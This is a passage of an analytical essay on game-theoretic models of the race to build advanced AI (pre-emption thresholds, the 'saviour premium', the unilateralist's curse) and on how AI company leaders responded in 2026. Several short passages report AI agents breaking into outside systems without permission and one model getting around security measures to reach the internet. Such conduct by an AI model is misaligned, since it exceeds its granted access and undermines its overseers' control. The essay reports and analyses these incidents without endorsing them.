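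They also give an example in which restraint requires far more trust. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

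Katzke and Futerman argue that the required trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, so verification could be far from perfect. This holds if the gap widens because mutual restraint has become more valuable, but not if it widens because losing has become worse. In the table above, lowering L from −10 to −40 at a risk of 20 per cent widens the gap from 18 to 30 but raises the required trust from 44 to 67 per cent.

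Trust may be harder to build than a model with two simple choices suggests. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that if trust is low enough, two firms race for ever in every equilibrium, because a firm that stopped first would probably be the only one to stop. In one of their examples with slightly more trust, the firms no longer stop together once transparency passes a certain level, and neither is willing to stop first until transparency reaches about four times that level.

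Talk of an unavoidable race can also reduce trust. Grace warns that people who assume their rivals are committed to winning may give up trying to coordinate with them. In a stag hunt, this could cause a race that neither side wanted, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side would race anyway.

Below q*, an actor gains by cheating even if it is certain that its rival is honest, so trust alone is not enough to sustain restraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* analyses governments in this position. Without monitoring, each government advances regardless of what the other does, and the benefit it expects from cooperation limits how much it will pay for verification.

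Two actors can also be on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose both have a q* of 10 per cent, but one puts the risk from its own system at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. The confident actor will build even if it fully trusts the cautious one to hold back. The cautious actor would have honoured an agreement, but it has to decide how to respond to a rival that will not stop.

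## Why a shared disaster may not deter once a rival keeps going

If an actor is certain that its rival will build a dangerous system regardless, holding back no longer protects the actor, because a disaster caused by the rival's system would strike it too. If the two systems are equally risky, the chance of ruin is the same whether or not the actor holds back. Its choice then affects only who gets the prize if there is no disaster.

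Tan, a finance researcher, turned this reasoning into a model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. He concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on such a race.

### Tan's two thresholds

Two actors compete to deploy AGI, and the race ends as soon as one of them does. Only the leader pays the unrecoverable investment, I. The expected payoffs at that moment are:

- for the leader: (1 − q)V − qD − I
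- for the follower: (1 − q)L − qD

Both actors expect to lose qD from a disaster, so this term drops out when an actor compares leading with following. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Leading is better if:

V − L > I/(1 − q)

Tan expects the winner to take almost everything, so he usually sets L to zero. Leading and following are then equally good when V equals I/(1 − q), which he calls the pre-emption threshold. When V is higher, each actor wants to deploy first.

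His second threshold leaves the rival out. It is the value of V at which deploying is worth exactly zero:

V = (I + qD)/(1 − q)

Tan calls this the survival threshold. It is the break-even formula for an actor without a rival, solved for the prize instead of the risk, and it rises with D. The "suicide region" lies between the two thresholds, where an actor expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more if its rival deploys first.

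With an investment of 1 and a 60 per cent chance that the system is safe, the thresholds are:

| Disaster cost (D) | Pre-emption threshold | Survival threshold | Threshold for both actors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 15 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 68.3 | 135 |

The last column is for a planner who adds up both actors' payoffs and so counts the disaster twice. Even an actor that deployed only when it expected to gain might deploy too early, because it would ignore its rival's loss.

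A larger D does not make anyone deploy sooner. If V is 20, each actor wants to deploy first whether D is 10 or 100, but deploying is worth 7 in the first case and −29 in the second.

The probability of disaster still matters a little, because it reduces the chance of collecting the prize. With V at 20, an actor without a rival would accept a risk of up to 63 per cent if D is 10, and 16 per cent if D is 100. An actor that was sure its rival was about to deploy would accept up to 95 per cent in both cases. If it had already spent the investment, I, it would accept any risk short of certain disaster.

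Tan describes losing as the end of a country's sovereignty, but his formulas give the loser a share of the prize, which cannot be less than zero. A negative payoff for the loser (L) would strengthen his result. If L were −10, an actor would deploy first to stop its rival from winning, even if a safe win were worth nothing to it.

The result would weaken if the follower still received a large share of the value of AGI. If it received a quarter, the pre-emption threshold would double to 3.33, and if it received half, there would never be a reason to deploy first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the modelling literature, cautions that most existing models assume winner-takes-all arms races, and that AI development need not follow that pattern.

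Tan places the race between the United States and China inside the suicide region, but offers no estimates of V, D or q to support this. He points out that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were warning of disaster. The speed-up fits his model, but it would also have happened if the leaders thought the risk was small. Tan also leaves the best time to deploy to later work. In his model, the value of AGI changes at random over time, as a share price does in models of financial options, but both thresholds compare payoffs only at the moment of deployment.

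### Two slips in the printed results

Tan's second proposition states when a suicide region exists, but the printed condition appears to be wrong. In his notation, where S is the follower's share of the total value V, but with q for the risk, the printed condition is:

D > ((1 − q)(1 − 2S)V − I)/q

This cannot be right, because V appears in it and neither threshold depends on V. Requiring the pre-emption threshold, I/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)), to be lower than the survival threshold, (I + qD)/((1 − S)(1 − q)), gives instead, for any S below one half:

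D > IS/((1 − 2S)q)

If the follower gets nothing, any positive D is enough. If it gets a quarter, D must be above 1.25 in the example. When S is zero, the printed condition tests whether a particular prize is below the survival threshold, not whether a suicide region exists. With V at 5, it requires D to be above 5. But if D is 4, the thresholds are 1.67 and 4.33, so a suicide region exists between them, although a prize of 5 is outside it.

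Tan's conclusion that the region widens with D is correct, but the third proposition has a sign error. It defines the region's size as the pre-emption threshold minus the survival threshold, which is negative and falls as D grows. Reversing the subtraction gives a width that grows by q/((1 − S)(1 − q)) for each unit of D. In the example, the width grows from 6.7 when D is 10 to 66.7 when D is 100.

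### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits survives and waiting is worth about zero. Here q is the chance that a first strike fails to destroy the enemy's weapons and the enemy retaliates. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (I + qD)/(1 − q), the same formula as the survival threshold. In the example, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the prize needed to justify a strike from 8.33 to 68.3. If better-protected missiles also raised the chance of retaliation from 40 to 90 per cent, the required prize would be 910.

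In Tan's AI race, the follower is too weak to retaliate if the leader controls its AGI. If the leader loses control, the follower suffers the disaster even though it deployed nothing.

However, this comparison changes the rival's behavior as well as the technology, because Tan assumes that the rival waits in the nuclear case and goes ahead in the AI case. A country that expects a nuclear attack may also do better by striking first, as in the stag hunt described earlier. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could end up at war this way, with each one's fear of attack increasing the other's. Conversely, an AI builder whose rival is sure to wait faces the nuclear formula, so a larger D does discourage it from deploying.

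A nuclear power can make an attack on itself less attractive by protecting its missiles, but an actor in an AI race cannot deter its rival in this way. The danger to the rival comes from the rival's own system, and the actor can increase that danger only through sabotage.

### Restraint inside the suicide region

Tan's conclusion seems to contradict the earlier finding that a large enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable. But the two are compatible, as his own payoffs imply, although he does not set them out in the following way. Suppose that V is 5, L is 0, I is 1 and q is 40 per cent, which puts both actors in the suicide region. If both try to deploy at once, suppose that each has an even chance of being first, and that only the first system is deployed and paid for. One actor's payoffs are then:

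| What happens | Payoff if D is 10 | Payoff if D is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys alone | −2 | −38 |
| Both try to deploy | −3 | −39 |
| Only the rival deploys | −4 | −40 |

If the rival deploys, the actor does better by 1 if it tries to deploy too, whether D is 10 or 100. This is the cancellation effect. If the rival waits, the actor does better by waiting too, and its advantage grows from 2 when D is 10 to 38 when D is 100. Racing together and waiting together are therefore both Nash equilibria, which makes the suicide region a stag hunt.

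Tan is right that racing is an equilibrium even when both actors expect to lose from it, but it is not the only one. He says his model starts with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default rather than as a choice that could be deterred. The model therefore does not consider the case in which both actors wait.

The older theory of pre-emption allows for mutual waiting. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that fear of being second can drive two firms to adopt a technology so early that leading is no better than following. They also found that if moving first brings only a small gain, both firms adopting late is an equilibrium. A race that has started can also slow down, as in the model by Fudenberg and Koh.

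The cancellation is also complete only if the actor is certain that its rival will deploy. In the example with D at 10, the actor should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 33 per cent likely to wait. With D at 100, the threshold falls to 2.6 per cent. The actor therefore needs much less trust in its rival to justify waiting when the disaster would be larger, provided that the rival would hold back for good or until the system was safe. If the rival would deploy a month later anyway, the actor has little reason to wait.

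Tan's result is most convincing when a rival has made a commitment it cannot reverse. If one actor could instead prove that it had given up deploying, its rival would do better to give up too, for a payoff of 0 instead of −2 or −38.

### The same cancellation in the RAND model

Abraham and colleagues found that a high cost of disaster can make restraint stable, but in their payoffs the cost affects a country's choice only if its rival keeps to the baseline. If the rival accelerates, the cost again cancels out. In the earlier example with a first-mover payoff of 100, the country then gains 12 by accelerating too, whether the shared cost, c, is 5, 15 or 1,000.

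The two models therefore differ in what they assume the rival will do. Abraham and colleagues ask whether two countries that have held back would keep doing so, while Tan asks what one country should do if the other has already gone ahead.

The cost of disaster, c, cancels out in the RAND model because it is counted in full whenever either country accelerates, even if the careful country develops AGI first. It would be more natural to count it only when a country that has cut corners develops AGI first. In the example, a careful country still wins 30 per cent of the time against an accelerating rival, so its expected cost would then be only 70 per cent of c. If c were above 40, restraint would be its better choice even against a rival certain to accelerate.

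### When the disaster counts again

Even when a rival keeps going, the size of the disaster matters if an actor that slows down still has some chance of finishing first. This is also the case in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a state that pauses alone may still win. In Tan's model, the follower has no such chance, because the race ends when the leader deploys.

Deterrence also depends on whether a second system adds a danger of its own. Suppose that the rival's system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster and that the actor's own system would add an independent 40 per cent chance. If both deploy, the total risk is 64 per cent, so joining in raises the actor's expected loss by 24 if D is 100. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an extra risk from the second country would change their game. Tan says that his cancellation still holds with more than two actors, but this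 is true only if nobody else deploys after the first system appears. That assumption is reasonable if a controlled AGI would let its owner stop everyone else. But if several companies release dangerous systems within a few months of each other, each adds to the risk.

Waiting can also make the actor's own system safer. In Tan's model, the chance of safety after a time τ is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which safety research makes progress. If λ is 0.3 a year, another year of work reduces a risk of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent. This does not help an actor whose rival is about to deploy, but it does if the rival is not ready. Tan accepts that an actor in that position can ignore the pre-emption threshold and weigh the disaster as if it had no rival. In the example with V at 5, it would wait about 16 months if D were 10 and nearly eight years if D were 100, because only then would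 it expect to break even. (These figures leave out impatience and any growth in the prize.)

The rival, too, might be more careful if nobody were chasing it. If the actor's withdrawal lowered the risk from the rival's system from 40 to 30 per cent, withdrawing would be the better choice in the example for any D above 10, even though the rival would then win for certain. With D at 100, withdrawing would be worth −30, compared with −39 for racing. But if an actor believes its rival is more reckless than itself, the larger D is, the stronger its reason to deploy, an effect Tan calls the "saviour premium".

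The disaster cancels out only if it is shared. A loss that fell only on whoever deployed would not appear in the follower's payoff, so it would not cancel out. In Tan's example, adding a private loss of 10 to the shared disaster would raise the pre-emption threshold from 1.67 to 8.33.

### Races in which the careless developer suffers alone

*To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and three colleagues, models this private kind of race. Its virtual developers tend to copy others who have done well rather than calculate the best choice, an approach known as evolutionary game theory. Two developers at a time race through a fixed number of steps. Unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work. Each step earns a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it works unsafely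 only half the time, the probability is p/2.

Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they begin safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous step.

The results depend mainly on whether the final prize or the benefits along the way matter more. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and each step brings a benefit of 4. If the race has 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so speed matters most. Han and colleagues call this the "early" regime. If the race has a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and the race is in the "late" regime.

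In the early regime, two developers share the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast but keep their winnings with a probability of only 1 − p. They would therefore be better off if both were safe when:

p > 1 − 1/s

This condition is not enough for safe behaviour to spread. Against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer gets half the prize or nothing, while an unsafe one gets the whole prize or half of it. Allowing for speed and setbacks, the unsafe developer earns 3s(1 − p) times as much on average, so safe behaviour spreads only when:

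p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk of a private setback is below 33 per cent, developers work unsafely and earn more than they would if everyone worked safely. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they still work unsafely, although they would all earn more if everyone worked safely. Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range. Above 78 per cent, the risk of a private setback is enough to make developers work safely. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a safe developer is more likely to have at least one unsafe opponent.

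In the late regime, conditionally safe developers can hold back unsafe ones. A developer that cuts corners gains an advantage for only one step, because its opponent then cuts corners too. With a safety cost of 1 per step and no monitoring, conditionally safe behaviour spreads once the risk of a setback exceeds 25 per cent. Below 50 per cent, however, developers would earn more if they were all unsafe, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking when the risk is between 25 and 50 per cent. But they measure social welfare by the developers' earnings alone, so their advice does not justify endangering other people, though it may suit an industry whose failures harm only itself.

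Who competes with whom also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the race on different networks. The results hardly changed when developers were arranged in a grid, each with the same number of rivals. But unsafe behaviour became less common at almost all levels of risk when a few developers had many connections and most had few.

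A related model predicts that developers become more careful as the private risk rises. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that the most common strategy in the model is to be always unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, to begin unsafely and then copy the opponent at 60 per cent, and to begin safely and then copy the opponent at 90 per cent. The evidence from people is weaker. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants made fewer unsafe choices at the highest private risk, but the estimated effect was small enough to be due to chance.

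Han and colleagues also tried a shared setback, in which a safe developer loses its earnings if its unsafe opponent fails. In the early regime this makes almost no difference, because a safe developer that has lost the race has little to lose. In the late regime, it doubles the risk needed for conditionally safe behaviour to spread, from 25 to 50 per cent. When a conditionally safe developer meets an unsafe one, both now face the same chance of ruin, so the risk gives neither an advantage, as in Tan's model. The risk still discourages unsafe behaviour towards a safe opponent, which is why 50 per cent is enough. The setback is still far milder than the disaster in Tan's model, because a developer can lose only what it has earned in the race.

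## What company leaders believe, say and do

To apply these models to a real company, we would need to know how much risk its leaders think they are taking. The heads of the largest AI companies have talked about disaster for years, but they rarely give a number, and when they do, it covers more than the risk from their own systems.

### The odds that leaders give

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has been the most specific, putting the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent in September 2025. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 per cent. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, declined to give a figure in a July 2025 interview, but called the risk definitely above zero and probably not negligible. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the risk is not zero. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025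 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, but did not say how likely a disaster was.

In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign it.

These figures cover AI as a whole, including systems that other companies build, so none of them is an own-system risk, q. Amodei's phrase could also cover much more than loss of control. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks. A leader could, without contradiction, put the risk to the world at 25 per cent and the risk from their own company's system at 2 per cent.

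Under the break-even formula, someone who would build without a rival at an own-system risk of 25 per cent must think disaster at most three times as bad as a safe win is good. But the published figures are not estimates of this own-system risk, q, so we can infer little about how bad a leader thinks a disaster would be from his decision to keep building.

Surveys of researchers are also hard to interpret. The research group AI Impacts conducted the previously mentioned survey of more than 2,700 researchers in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5 per cent. When the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent, although a disaster with one particular cause cannot be likelier than a disaster with any cause. The answers also predate the far more capable systems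 of 2026.

In their recent warnings, company leaders describe possible events more than they estimate probabilities. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned in January 2026 of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

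In a post on 14 September, Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that power could become concentrated in one person or company (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). The second danger concerns the value of a safe loss, L, rather than the disaster cost, D. It gives a company a reason to race even if it thinks AI is perfectly controllable.

### The saviour premium

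Many people who fear AI build it anyway because they think somebody else would build it less carefully. Tan adds this belief to his model by letting an actor assume that its own system would be safer than its rival's. If q is the actor's own risk and q′ is the rival's, and the loser gets no share of the prize, the gain from deploying first rather than second is:

(1 − q)V − I + D(q′ − q)

The last term, the "saviour premium", is the size of the disaster multiplied by the difference in safety between the two systems. It is what the actor thinks it gains by replacing a more dangerous system with its own. If the two systems are equally risky, the term is zero and the size of the disaster again has no effect on the choice.

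Suppose the investment, I, is 1, and an actor puts its own risk at 40 per cent and its rival's at 45 per cent.

| Disaster cost (D) | Saviour premium | Prize above which the actor wants to deploy first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | −6.67 |

Once D is above 20, the actor would deploy first even if winning were worth nothing to it. A gap of five percentage points is enough for this, even though the actor believes that deploying carries a 40 per cent chance of ruin.

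The leaders who fear disaster most may therefore race hardest. If two leaders believe the gap is five points, but one thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as the other does, the more frightened leader's premium is ten times as large.

Fear has this effect only if the leader is also confident in their own precautions. A leader who thinks all advanced systems are equally dangerous has no premium, and one who thinks a rival is more careful has a negative premium. For the latter, a larger D is a reason to let the rival go first.

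The premium also depends on believing that the rival will not stop. With V at 5 and D at 100, deploying first is worth −38 in the example and letting the rival deploy is worth −45, but both actors would get 0 if neither deployed. If each has an even chance of being first when both try, the actor should wait once it thinks its rival is more than about 8 per cent likely to wait. That threshold was 2.6 per cent when the two systems were equally risky, and it would be about 36 per cent if the actor put its rival's risk at 80 per cent. A low opinion of a rival's safety work therefore makes a mutual halt harder to reach, but a halt may still require only modest confidence that the rival will wait.

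### Why several firms cannot all be the safest

Tan links the premium to the "unilateralist's curse", which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. They considered a group of people who share a goal, each of whom can take some irreversible step alone. Each person honestly estimates whether the step would do good. If even one decides that it would, that person takes it, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the group.

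Suppose building a system would be a mistake, and each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough. The chance that at least one builds it is 41 per cent, or 65 per cent with ten companies. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer to the judgement of the group. If the five companies built only when a majority thought it safe, the chance of the mistake would fall below 1 per cent. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because companies that hire from the same pool and read the same research tend to make the same errors.

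The curse comes from optimism about one's own project, and the premium from believing that a rival's project is worse. A founder can easily hold both beliefs, and the two effects then reinforce each other.

At most one company can be safer than all the others. If three companies each put their own risk at 10 per cent and the others' at 30 per cent, and D is 100, each sees a saviour premium of 20. If the true risk is 30 per cent for all three, the premium is zero, and each company is hurrying to prevent a danger that it poses as much as the others do.

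A company can easily misjudge how its safety compares with its rivals', because it sees its own precautions in detail and very little of theirs. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. That is a good reason to distrust any company's claim to be safer than the rest, though some of these claims may be true. Tan expects companies that spend different amounts on safety research to differ in how safe they are.

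### The case for joining the race

OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 that when human-level AI came within reach, a leading research organisation should be able to put everyone's interests above its own. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned against a late-stage race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. That promise is close to what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend, although OpenAI itself would judge whether its rival was careful enough.

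Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they expected their company to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would otherwise have been. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, later started xAI and, according to Tan, presented it as a necessary correction to OpenAI and Google. Each company set out to be the safer choice but also added a competitor to the AI race.

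Company leaders usually reply that if they abstained, the race would only lose a careful competitor. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. According to Tan, Altman similarly argues that an AGI developed by democracies under American leadership is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

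Tan cites Amodei as someone who thinks he must outpace less careful rivals. But in his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea of rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. When a particular safety practice attracts a recruit to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

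Amodei admits to a tension in this strategy. Leading the industry gives a company more influence over the others, but staying ahead also speeds everyone up. A company that joins the race could therefore raise or lower the overall risk. Suppose two companies are racing, and the system of either would carry a 40 per cent risk. A third company, with a risk of 30 per cent, joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning. If nothing else changes, the average risk falls to 36.7 per cent. But if the extra competition adds more than 3.3 percentage points to every company's risk, the average ends up higher than before. If the other two also follow the third company's example and cut their risk to 35 per cent, competition can add up to 6.7 points before the third company's entry does net harm.

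Nobody has measured either effect. In most of the models described earlier, another competitor adds risk, but those models leave out this kind of influence. Amodei's evidence for the influence is his own account of the company's recruitment, which shows that rivals took an interest in certain practices but not that their systems became safer.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best current safety practice is badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can influence its rivals from second place, as Amodei concedes.

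### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that ties pausing to how far ahead it is. This makes sense in many of the models, because a company that is well ahead can spend time on safety and still win. But the commitment is weakest when the leading companies are close together, which is often when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If every company adopted the same policy, at most one of them could be far enough ahead for the commitment to apply.

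Over the following months, AI agents at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into or accessed outside systems without permission. Amodei said he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September because of the most serious of these incidents and because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Amodei asked each company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, access similar to an employee's. He also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, which does not require it to slow down.

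Amodei also explained why he now favoured a slowdown that he would have thought pointless in 2023. The models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have shown little about the dangers of later ones. He believes that even one or two extra years of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His argument resembles Bostrom's case for pausing once an advanced system exists.

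Altman agreed that the industry should slow its pace and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to prevent loss of control if the dangerous behaviour occurs during training or internal testing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support, though Washington and Beijing both rejected a slowdown. Outlook India noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

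OpenAI went beyond its statement of support that month by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

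In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The results were mixed, because the company has been reluctant to expose its intellectual property. thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that in November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

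On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's most substantial slowdown yet. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining would start in January at the earliest instead of November, and later if security and alignment had not improved enough. The company had also delayed full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones.

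Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei asked Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as his own company's wait.

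The Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks. The company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Its smaller research projects continued. The company also says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

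*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Whether six weeks is substantial depends on how large a company's lead is. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a repost on a partisan site, reports his view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but at most a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese companies.

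The six-week delay looks smaller beside the speed of progress that METR reported. If AI has nearly doubled the pace of research, a company that loses six weeks of a year can still make up to 92 weeks of progress at the old rate in the remaining 46. The delay gives safety researchers more time before the next model, but it does not slow the company to its pace of a year or two ago.

Google appears to have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have trained them before the September debate, and the count does not show how much care went into them. Still, the releases suggest that restraint by two companies did not stop the whole industry.

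### What would make a leader stop

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

Almost anyone could agree with this statement, because it compares not building with a certain loss of control. It does not give the probability of losing control at which OpenAI would stop, so someone who would accept a 1 per cent risk and someone who would accept a 50 per cent risk could both agree with it.

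Amodei also sets no threshold for his promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi asks why Amodei believes that it can be, and how he would find out if he were wrong. The November essay gives no test for this. It says that developers can make the risks "very small" and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a reasonable objection to treating q as a constant, but a company that can lower q still has to decide what value is acceptable.

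He gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first depends on a rival. The other two mean that V is high and q can be made low, so he would apparently want to build even if everyone else had agreed to stop. In the models, an actor like that puts the risk below its break-even probability, and self-interest would not make it keep to a permanent ban. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

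OpenAI's position is similar. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company's essay calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman and Brockman also argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding, a danger that the definition of misalignment leaves out. They therefore want limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI may be, which developers could relax as safety methods and human abilities improved.

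The two companies disagree about who should enforce any limit on developers. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI relies on standards agreed between laboratories and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them. Amodei wants a law and argues that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution. If the leaders are below their break-even probabilities, his approach is more realistic, because trust alone would not sustain a voluntary agreement.

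### Do smaller disasters slow a race?

Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would have a decisive effect. Some people expect one to frighten developers into cooperating, as Chernobyl changed attitudes to nuclear power. An accident may persuade everyone that a full disaster would be worse than they had thought, but in Tan's model, raising the expected harm from a disaster (D) does not change the decision to deploy first. If each actor believes its own system is safer, the accident may even speed up the race. Tan makes an exception for an accident bad enough to bring in new liability rules or a way of sharing the winner's gains.

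The incidents of 2026 are an early test of Tan's view. They were far milder than the failures of power grids or financial markets that he has in mind, yet OpenAI paused training after one of them and Amodei cited another when he called for a slowdown. OpenAI's pause shows that such events can make a company slow down. It is harder to judge Tan's claim that they do not change the course of the race by themselves.

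One weakness in Tan's argument is that an incident of this kind mainly changes beliefs about how likely disaster is, not how bad it would be. In 2026, people learned that existing methods of control fail more easily than they had thought, and how this affects an actor depends on whose methods that actor comes to doubt. The table uses the earlier example (V = 5, I = 1, D = 100) and adds ten percentage points to the risk from any system that an incident discredits.

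| What the actor concludes | Own risk | Rival's risk | Saviour premium | Gain from deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 40% | 45% | 5 | 7 |
| Only the rival is less safe than it thought | 40% | 55% | 15 | 17 |
| Both are less safe than it thought | 50% | 55% | 5 | 6.5 |
| Only its own system is less safe than it thought | 50% | 45% | −5 | −3.5 |

An actor's reason to hurry more than doubles after an accident at a rival's company, but can disappear after one at its own. OpenAI's decision to stop training after a failure in its own system is consistent with the last row. Amodei told every company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it, and pointed out that Anthropic had had similar, less severe ones, although by this reasoning Anthropic should have sped up. His conclusion matches the third row, where the premium is unchanged and the actor still prefers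 to deploy first if its rival is about to.

The simplest remaining explanation for Anthropic's slowdown is that no rival was about to deploy a system that would end the race. A six-week delay by a company that thinks it has months fits Tan's model quite well. A company holding back while a competitor was overtaking it would be much stronger evidence against it.

The timing also weakens the link with the incidents. Amodei said no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the November delay. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. A company in a race has good reason to do that even if it cares little about loss of control, because a rival that stole the weights could catch up at once. The pause in releases was likewise a response to misuse by customers, which Anthropic wanted to become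 better at detecting.

Several private motives could have had the same effect as fear of a shared disaster. For example, a company whose agents break into someone else's computers may have to pay for the damage. The company alone would bear that loss, so it would count even in Tan's model. Amodei wants existing liability law to stay in force, with developers responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. None of the companies has said how much the prospect of lawsuits affected its decisions.

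Reputation may matter more. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's reputation for responsibility helps it recruit, so slowing down helps the company as well as hurting it. Anthropic also went public in November. While it was still preparing to do so, Karpf (2026) stressed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race whose pace it proposed to regulate. Business Standard, by contrast, describes investors as a source of pressure to release models quickly.

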